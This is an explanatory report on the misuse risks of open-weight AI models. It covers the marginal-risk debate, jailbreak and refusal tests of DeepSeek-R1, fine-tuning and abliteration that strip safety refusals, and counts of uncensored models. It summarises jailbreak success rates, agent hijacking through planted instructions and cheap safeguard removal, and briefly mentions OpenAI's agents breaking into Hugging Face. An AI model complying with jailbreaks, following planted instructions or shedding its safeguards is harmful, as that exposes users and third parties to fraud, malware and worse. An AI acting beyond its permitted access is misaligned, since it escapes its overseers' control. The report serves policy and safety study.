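| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
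| Cyberattacks (malware) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sexual fakes of real people | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

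Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps, and it found added risk. The studies were weakest on the most important step, showing what open models added. Those on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of this.

The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that have to escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense. The MIT group's biological study didn't mention controls on raw materials or on the machines that make DNA. Seger and colleagues, whose work received the malware score, gave no examples of the attacks they had in mind and didn't compare open models with closed ones that users can trick.

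Kapoor and colleagues judged six out of seven studies incomplete, but this is limited evidence about the whole field, because they sampled one study per topic and some of those studies weren't designed to compare open models with anything. They also said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Their group had a stake in the answer, since it included people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

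Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own, the automated search for software flaws and sexual fakes of real people. They judged the added risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. Attackers already had free tools for finding software flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, both models spotted it. A closed service would also struggle to police such requests, because attackers and defenders would ask the same questions.

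The finding on software flaws held only if defenders kept better access to the best tools and used them, and if the balance between attack and defence didn't change dramatically as models improved. Kapoor and colleagues warned in their summary that low marginal risk today doesn't prove that the risk will stay low. The 2024 result therefore applies to a 2026 model only if those conditions still hold.

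### The NTIA chooses to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. When the NTIA asked for public comments, many commenters urged it to focus on marginal risk. They included Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats.

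The NTIA (2024) published its report on 30 July 2024. It took over the idea and made the test harder to pass. Under the NTIA's definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

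The second condition relied on a distinction between large and small models that was already becoming less clear. The president's order had described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but the NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

The NTIA admitted that current evidence could hardly show whether any risk met all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results provide a baseline but don't show how much risk the next release will add. The agency conceded that evidence strong enough to justify blocking a release might appear only after that release.

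The NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't show either that restrictions on open-weight models were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be. It recommended that the government hold off for the time being, collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway".

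This answer was defensible in July 2024, but it relied on the government to monitor these risks and respond to them effectively, and the agency itself said the government lacked the capacity to do that for many of them. Restrictions also work best before an ability appears in an open model. If open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, officials have at most a year to notice a dangerous ability, agree that it has crossed a threshold and put a rule into force.

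### How developers wrote the idea into their release rules

By January 2025, much of the field had accepted the idea. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the one by Bengio and colleagues, described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge greater openness by its marginal risk. There was less agreement on what to compare a model with, as two companies' rules show.

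Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* objected that nobody could tell what "uniquely" meant. Perhaps no model would ever qualify if it were ruled out whenever a rival's model could help with the same attack or a small group of human experts could manage it.

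Meta has since changed the wording. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers open and closed releases, places a model at the "high" level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to such an attack. A model can now count if it makes an attack much cheaper, even if there are other ways to carry the attack out. The word "uniquely" still appears in one of the two routes to the top level, "critical". Meta also requires the outcome to be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it on that scale or at that cost with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. Meta tests comparable models, both its own and other developers', and publishes the results for context, but it judges whether an outcome is "net new" against a world without general-purpose AI.

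OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, a later model can't look harmless merely because the previous year's model was nearly as good.

Under the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI mentioned the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Fortune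 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The conditions offer some protection, but it isn't hard to have stronger safeguards than a developer that has published weights with no working ones. In that case, the protection depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself, against a baseline that already includes the other company's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to explain how the company complies with California and EU rules, still describes the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach. For the gpt-oss release in August 2025, OpenAI gave extra weight to how the model compared with open and closed models already available, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

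### The moving baseline

When each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, large increases in risk can pass unnoticed. For example, if each new open model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the level left by the last one, a regulator that blocks only releases adding more than 10% would block none of them, even as the total risk kept growing.

| After release | Risk (start = 100) | Increase over previous release | Increase over start |
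|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

The regulator approves all ten releases, and the risk ends 63% above where it began. If the regulator had compared each release with the original level of risk, the second would have broken the limit. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because ten different companies might each publish one model and truthfully report that it made little difference.

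The figures only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody can measure a language model's danger to the nearest 5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", and calls it a slippery slope to judge an open release against the previous one. The danger is greater with open weights because an open release stays in the baseline permanently, whereas withdrawing a closed model lowers the baseline again.

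The NTIA's third condition uses this kind of moving baseline, and the agency seems to have seen the danger. It wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another that is just as unsafe. The warning is sensible, but none of the three conditions enforces it.

The moving baseline is still useful to a regulator deciding on a single release, because it shows what that release would change. By the time the tenth model is ready, the first nine are on thousands of hard drives, so blocking the tenth would avoid only about 8 of the 63 points. But the moving baseline gives the wrong answer when a regulator is deciding how much risk to allow in total. That decision needs a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 one OpenAI used.

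The table also treats risk as growing smoothly, which may be too optimistic. Amodei had described biological attacks as a series of steps, some of which the models of 2023 could fill in. If an attacker needs help with every step, a model that helps with all but one may add almost no risk, and a slightly better model may make the attack possible. Reassuring comparisons of earlier models would then be little help in judging the next release.

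### Which comparison to use

A new open model that can guide someone with a biology degree through a difficult laboratory procedure might add a lot of risk compared with web search. It would add little compared with a closed model that has the same skill and is easy to trick, and none compared with an equally skilled open model released a month earlier. All three results could be accurate, so a developer who wants to publish the model and a critic who wants to stop it can each cite one that supports their position.

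Comparing open models with closed ones is especially tricky because open models usually reach a given ability later. If the test measures only ability, an open model that trails the best closed one by six months will nearly always seem to add nothing. But its release lets people use that ability without anyone watching. The fair comparison is therefore with the closed model as people can actually use it, including its refusals, filters and bans, and their weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues asked for roughly this when they told researchers to examine how good closed models' protections are instead of assuming that the models are safe.

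The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That is sensible, but few open models would ever surpass the best closed ones, and a model can become dangerous while still behind them. The framework cautions that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm follows, since people go on to alter the model.

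No common standard has emerged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The 2026 framework found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with any baseline, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues published their method. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

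### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is this thin, much depends on who has to supply it. The NTIA put the burden on those who want restrictions, which it said should require "significant evidence of risk". Kapoor and colleagues took a similar position, asking policymakers to justify rules that would heavily burden open developers. GitHub told the NTIA that the available evidence didn't support government restrictions. That was true, but six of the seven studies had been too incomplete to supply such evidence, so its absence was weak support for either side.

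Amodei instead wanted to require developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model. The main argument for this is that a company can later release a harmless model it held back, but can't take back a dangerous one it has published. Developers can also run tests before release, while critics asked to prove misuse would need records that mostly don't exist for open models.

But hospitals and researchers go without a model while its release is delayed, and the NTIA feared that a ban would cut off research that might show whether the models are dangerous. No developer can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, so requiring such proof amounts to a ban. A narrower requirement is easier to defend. Developers would test for a few named dangers before release, compare the results with a stated baseline and publish them. This would be hardest on small developers, who may not be able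 to afford the testing.

The dispute is sharpest over harms too rare to measure by counting incidents. Suppose that the chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon is 1% a year, and that an open model doubles it to 2%. The chance of five years without an attack falls only from 95% to 90%, so five such years would be almost no evidence about whether the model had doubled the danger. Yet if an attack would kill a million people, the extra percentage point would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. Incidents can provide evidence about phishing, which happens every day, but for biological weapons they would provide it only after a catastrophe.

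OpenAI says in a footnote that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards even if they have never occurred. The practical alternative to waiting for such harm is to test what people can do with a model's help and treat the results as an early sign. These tests are limited, because a person who succeeds at a laboratory exercise is still some way from carrying out an attack.

### What defenders of the method reply

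Their best reply is that nearly everything fails the older test of whether someone could use it to do harm. People can make sexual fakes with Photoshop or break into a company's network with the help of Metasploit, a free security-testing program, and anyone can borrow a chemistry textbook from a library. If the potential for harm were enough to forbid a release, all of these would be forbidden. People tolerate them because the harm they add is small compared with their uses, which is a judgement about marginal risk. The NTIA similarly said that looking at marginal risk avoids stricter rules for open models than for other systems with much the same balance of risks and benefits.

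This rules out a crude absolute standard, but not every fixed limit. Governments also cap the total pollution in a river, and a factory isn't exempt from the cap because it adds little to what its neighbours discharge. A limit on the overall danger from AI would work the same way, but nobody knows how to measure that danger.

Defenders of the method can fairly say that the moving baseline misuses it. Kapoor and colleagues allowed researchers to choose other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and the sixth step of their method requires researchers to say how they expect models to improve. They also acknowledged that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and was never meant to settle release decisions by itself. People who cite low marginal risk as a sufficient reason to publish a model are claiming more than they did.

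### What was left of the warnings of 2023

The marginal-risk test most weakened the warnings that rested on a model's answers. The senators' example of the fake son failed at the fourth step, and their worry about spam and fraud needed evidence from filters and victims. Their fears about sexual imagery were much better supported, because researchers did find added harm there. Ladish's forecast of personalised phishing remained unresolved, because the one phishing study that Kapoor and colleagues examined hadn't measured what he predicted.

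The RAND and OpenAI results also count against Hinton's Radio Shack comparison, if he meant the models of early 2024.

Measuring marginal risk did little to weaken the conditional warnings of Amodei and Seger, which concerned later models. If anything, the method made their claim easier to test. Researchers could remove the safeguards from a stronger model and see whether people with basic training got further with it than they would have in 2021.

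## Refusal tests and the DeepSeek-R1 alarm of 2025

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The alarm over R1 began with tests in which researchers sent it harmful requests and counted how many it answered. Such tests are quicker and cheaper than observing what people can do with a model's help.

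### Cisco's 50 requests

On Friday 31 January, less than two weeks after the release, the network-equipment company Cisco published a test that its researchers had run with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an automated program searched for a jailbreak, a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals. It found one for all 50, so R1's attack success rate was 100%. The test cost less than $50 to run.

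R1 failed one test, under attack, and Cisco didn't report how often it answered the same requests when someone simply typed them in. Press reports made the result sound broader. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model "failed every single test", and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* made the same claim.

The other models' scores got less attention. Capacity Media reported 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1, which Cisco's post identifies as the early version o1-preview. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o scored 86%, which TechRadar misattributed to a nonexistent "GPT 1.5 Pro". A reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o hardly did better than R1.

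The reader had a point, at least about Llama. With only 50 requests, R1's true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%, and its two-request gap with Llama could easily be chance. Its 37-request gap with o1-preview is too large to be chance.

Anyone had been able to download Llama 3.1 405B since July 2024, and by Cisco's measure R1 was only slightly more likely than that model to answer harmful requests. Any added danger would have come from R1 being more capable, which Cisco didn't test.

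Cisco used a single attack program and a single setting, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. This makes the results easy to repeat, but another attack might have ranked the models differently, and a real attacker can try several. A low score under one attack is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is fairly good evidence that it isn't. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it mentions its own AI security product in the post and advises companies to add third-party safeguards.

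### What a refusal test can show

A refusal test measures how often a model answers, not whether its answers are correct. Suppose one model responds to 50 questions about making a poison with confident nonsense, while another refuses 49 and answers the last one correctly. The first scores 100% and the second 2%, but the second would be more useful to a poisoner. The score also doesn't show whether anyone acted on an answer.

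Graders also differ on how to score answers that neither refuse nor help. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused only about 68% of risky questions, ten percentage points fewer than the best model tested, but gave no answers that the graders considered harmful. Its failure rate would therefore be about 32% if every failure to refuse counted, and zero if only harmful answers did.

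Refusal tests are most informative about hosted services, where users can't alter the model. For downloaded weights, a good score shows only how the model behaves before anyone modifies it. A bad score is more useful because it shows that someone could misuse the model without modifying it.

### Amodei's remark and what Anthropic added later

Dario Amodei told the ChinaTalk podcast, in an interview published on 5 February 2025, that DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out hard-to-find information about bioweapons. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" (Schneider, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*).

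He immediately added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, but said that models might be later that year or perhaps the next. That timing was consistent with the dates he had given the Senate in 2023.

He used "worst" to mean that the model didn't refuse. He didn't say how much of its information was correct, or whether it contained more knowledge than other models. He also didn't name a version or give any figures, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim.

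Anthropic supplied some of the missing details over the following months. It raised concerns about R1 by name in a filing to the White House on 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), according to The Decoder. In June, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) told a House committee that systems from companies like DeepSeek carried the same risks as Anthropic's own but lacked the measures to reduce them. He said the main sign of any intervention in those systems was that they conformed to Chinese Communist Party doctrine.

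Written answers from that hearing, evidently Anthropic's and published by the U.S. Congress (2025), are more precise. Anthropic had tested R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization. According to these answers, DeepSeek's R1 models often complied with harmful requests on such topics but lacked abilities that would create materially new national security risks. The update did about as well as the original R1 on the biodefence tests, and in most areas it was about six months behind the leading American models.

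By Anthropic's own account, R1 readily answered questions about biological weapons, but its answers weren't informed enough to matter much. Quoted alone, "the worst of basically any model" makes the finding sound far more serious than it was.

Amodei told Schneider that, from a security perspective, the difference between open and closed models was in some respects "overblown", and that how powerful a model is mattered most. He still urged DeepSeek to take safety seriously.

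### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published its own safety results in a later version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Some of the comparison scores date from April, so DeepSeek published the results at least three months after releasing the weights. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature on 17 September.

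The company wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 kinds of harm. It gave them to several models, first directly and then combined with jailbreaks, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Model | Asked directly | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
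| DeepSeek-V3, without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter is part of DeepSeek's hosted service, so people who download the weights get R1 without it. It checks each conversation for suspicious keywords, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the flagged conversations. The filter works largely by blocking entire answers. With it on, the service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak attempts.

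DeepSeek concluded that the unfiltered model had a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for direct questions, but under attack R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The company also wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well. This is true only of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, compared with 28.9% without the filter.

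The figures for other developers' models include the effects of any filters those companies run. That is appropriate for comparing the risk of misuse, though it would make a comparison of training methods unfair.

On HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used, unfiltered R1 got a safety score of 35 out of 100, against 72.7 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright, because HarmBench marks models down for supplying song lyrics, as R1 did. This is a reasonable complaint about the benchmark, but it can't explain the 85.9% on DeepSeek's own questions, only a small part of which concerned intellectual property.

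DeepSeek had an incentive to make R1 look good, so its figures are the strongest support for Cisco's main finding. They also show that R1 would not answer everything, since the unfiltered model gave an unsafe answer to about one in four direct questions.

DeepSeek went further than its critics on one point, acknowledging that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It advised other companies that host the model to add a similar filter.

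### The American government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

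Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's hosted service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the company's filter didn't affect the results.

One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. Its score would help show how much of the gap came from training and how much from the filters around closed models, but NIST's summary doesn't give it separately.

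CAISI was hardly a neutral tester. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". But its jailbreak figure is close to the one DeepSeek published about the original R1, so it is hard to attribute the figure to political bias.

Lutnick said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That makes sense for a company choosing a supplier, but a weaker model is less worrying when the concern is misuse. The best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, so a hacker who got past both models' refusals would have had more use for the American one.

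Other testers reported much lower rates for R1. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found 12% unsafe answers, against 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They had tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) scored R1-0528 at 30% on harmful requests and 39.6% with jailbreaks, against 5.8% and 0% for OpenAI's o3.

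R1 complied with anywhere from 12% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the test and the version of the model. These percentages mean little without knowing how each test was run. R1's ranking is more reliable, since it did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models every time. Even the ranking can change as attackers find new methods, and CAISI later wrote that security evaluations need to "constantly evolve and adapt".

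### Whether cheap training was to blame

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model, supports part of this claim. R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks more than twice as often as V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

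But o1 was a reasoning model too, and its preview version did best in Cisco's test. In the FlagEval tests, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has open weights like R1, scored only 2.1% with jailbreaks. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reported that smaller R1 models given further safety training refused harmful requests without losing their reasoning ability.

A simpler explanation, given in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, is that DeepSeek did too little safety training. The company labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and used them to train a grader, which then rewarded R1 for safe answers. However, it used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. This suggests that DeepSeek chose to prioritize other goals, and it could have chosen differently at modest cost.

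### Data, censorship and competition

DeepSeek also raised concerns other than misuse. In response to the same White House request that Anthropic answered in March, OpenAI warned that the Chinese state could force DeepSeek to hand over user data or compromise critical infrastructure. OpenAI described the company as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", according to The Decoder.

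Governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 cited privacy and information security. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of January, and Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices around the same time. These restrictions had nothing to do with whether R1 would help a criminal, though they are sometimes listed alongside Cisco's test as if they confirmed its result.

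CAISI's evaluation covered several of these worries. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email on a user's behalf. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents harmed their own users by sending phishing emails and giving away passwords.

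One reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) combined two of these findings in the claim that Chinese models are "easier to subvert" and more likely to push party narratives. These are separate problems, as becomes clear when someone runs the weights instead of using DeepSeek's service.

| Worry | Who would suffer | Effect of running the weights yourself |
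|---|---|---|
| The model answers harmful requests | The user's victims | Worse, because DeepSeek's filter is gone |
| Attackers hijack an agent | The user | None: the weakness is in the model |
| The model repeats party narratives | The user and the user's readers | Little: CAISI found them in the downloaded models |
| DeepSeek passes data to the Chinese state | The user | The risk largely disappears, since no data has to go to DeepSeek |
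| American companies lose customers | Those companies | None, or worse, because anyone can offer the model |

The worry about competition had less to do with safety than any of the others. CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. NIST reported this alongside the security findings, though a higher price is not a safety risk. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nonetheless risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and by 2026 CAISI found the newer DeepSeek V4 cheaper than comparable American models.

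### What had held up by the end of 2025

The claim that attacks easily got past R1's refusals had held up well. Cisco's sample was small, but DeepSeek and the US government reached similar results with their own questions. Most leading closed models did resist better, as claimed, but GPT-4o, also a closed model, did nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, where 86% of attacks on it succeeded.

Llama 3.1 405B, an American model six months older than R1, did about as badly in Cisco's test, so the suggestion that R1 was uniquely bad was wrong. Llama drew no comparable alarm over its refusals, which suggests that the reaction to R1 had much to do with its Chinese origin and sudden fame.

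There was also no good evidence that R1 had made biological attacks easier. Anthropic, which had raised the alarm, told Congress that it hadn't found materially new risks. It was too early to judge Amodei's forecast that models might become dangerous "later this year, perhaps next year", because its period ran to the end of 2026. The refusal tests couldn't measure how much crime the model would lead to, and hackers' later use of DeepSeek is a separate kind of evidence.

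DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed the weakness. In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

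## How easily safeguards come off and how many uncensored models exist

The jailbreaks that prompted the alarm about DeepSeek have to work again on each request. Someone with a model's weights can instead remove its refusals once and share the altered model.

### The price of removing refusals

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on a single graphics chip, for less than $200, had removed nearly all of the model's refusals. Ladish had earlier forecast a wave of personalised spam after the LLaMA leak. In one test, the largest Llama 2 chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused five. The change did not measurably reduce the model's ability, as its score on a broad exam of academic and professional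 subjects went from 62% to 63%.

The comparison slightly overstates the method's effect, because a simple wording trick had already cut the unaltered models' refusals to between 35% and 55% on another test. Lermen and his co-authors also counted refusals, not correct answers. They kept the altered model and the details of their method private. They thought the models of the day posed a limited risk of misuse, but that later models would probably be much more dangerous.

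Since then, removing safeguards has come to require almost no money or skill. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free program automated the whole job. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the reporters that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do what once took a senior employee of a leading laboratory. That can only be true of small models, since a laptop at that price can't hold a large one.

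People published about 89 newly uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounted for 54% of new uncensored models in early 2026. At that share, people using other methods published roughly 155 a month, more than the earlier 89, so the program can't explain all of the growth.

10a Labs found that 61% of the producers it identified had published only one uncensored model.

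### The censuses

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most detailed count of 2025. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for listings whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay", and found 8,608 from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. These made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site at the time.

Sokhansanj tested whether the labels were accurate by putting 50 requests to 20 of the altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. An earlier draft of the study reported 74.1% and 18.8%, and the older figure still circulates.

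The requests varied in how dangerous they were. One asked for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and another for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is a problem only under Chinese rules. The results for plainly harmful instructions are therefore more informative. Altered models complied with more than three-quarters of these, while ordinary models complied with almost none. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were nonsense or errors, which Sokhansanj took as a sign that they had lost little ability. But a model can lose ability and still write coherently, so Lermen's exam scores are better evidence, at least for Llama 2.

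One widely repeated figure from the study is wrong. 10a Labs cites the study as showing that the top 5% of producers made 60% of the uncensored models, but the 60% is a share of downloads. The "top 5%" also looks like a slip in Sokhansanj's summary. In the body of the article, the top five accounts have 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 have 85.8%, whereas 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts.

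10a Labs published its own count in September 2026, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched Hugging Face with a longer list of terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and discarded 30% as irrelevant. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, most of which other users had made so that the models would run on home computers. The rest were blends of several models or collections of harmful training data. No person checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

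News organisations have tracked uncensored models by counting Hugging Face listings labelled "abliterated", after a popular way of removing refusals by editing the weights directly. WXXI News reported about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. By October the number had passed 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

| Source | Counted up to | What was counted | Number |
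|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Listings that match words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Listings for "abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | October 2026 | Listings for "abliterated" models | Over 8,000 |

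The table doesn't show a trend from top to bottom, because each source counted something different. The growth from 600 to 8,000 is real, since both figures use roughly the same measure, but part of it may reflect people switching to that method from older ones.

### What the counts miss

Duplicates inflate every figure except the 3,471, which excludes repackaged copies. Other users repackaged each original model 2.4 times on average, so a search that includes these copies returns more than three results per original. The originals also include many versions of the same few model families, mainly Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

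Download counts are a better guide to how much these models are used, but still an unreliable one. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people account for those downloads. One person may download the same model every day onto a newly rented server, while another may download ten models, try each briefly and delete them.

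The counts also don't distinguish criminal uses from other uses. "Roleplay" was one of Sokhansanj's search words, so the search can return models that write erotic fiction or keep up crude private conversations along with models that write malware. Some professionals need models that don't refuse. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers have to examine malicious code. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. The developer of the removal program told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that AI is a tool like a search engine. He objected to a very small group of companies deciding what it may say.

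To get a better idea of how people actually use uncensored models, 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that ran on them. It found 1,643 applications and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous and had no category for harmless software, though 16% of the applications processed documents and 37% were general chatbots. Few of the applications seem to have had many users. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of about seven each.

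In other ways the counts are too low, because a keyword search can't find models that have innocent names or that people share privately or on other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls finding them at scale the biggest barrier to research. Instead of relying on search words alone, the study used software that learned from a small set of known examples, and it identified 11,000 uncensored models, according to 10a Labs.

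### Why local use is hard to observe

Developers have no logs of local use, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can sometimes tell from an uploaded model's weights which model it came from. This helps them track how altered copies spread, but it doesn't show what conversations people have with those copies.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet that found 175,000 machines running open models in 130 countries, all left exposed by their owners through choice or carelessness. About 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the exposed machines could do more than write text, for example run code or connect to other systems. The scan didn't measure how many machines were used for crime, and it missed any behind a firewall, as a careful criminal's would be.

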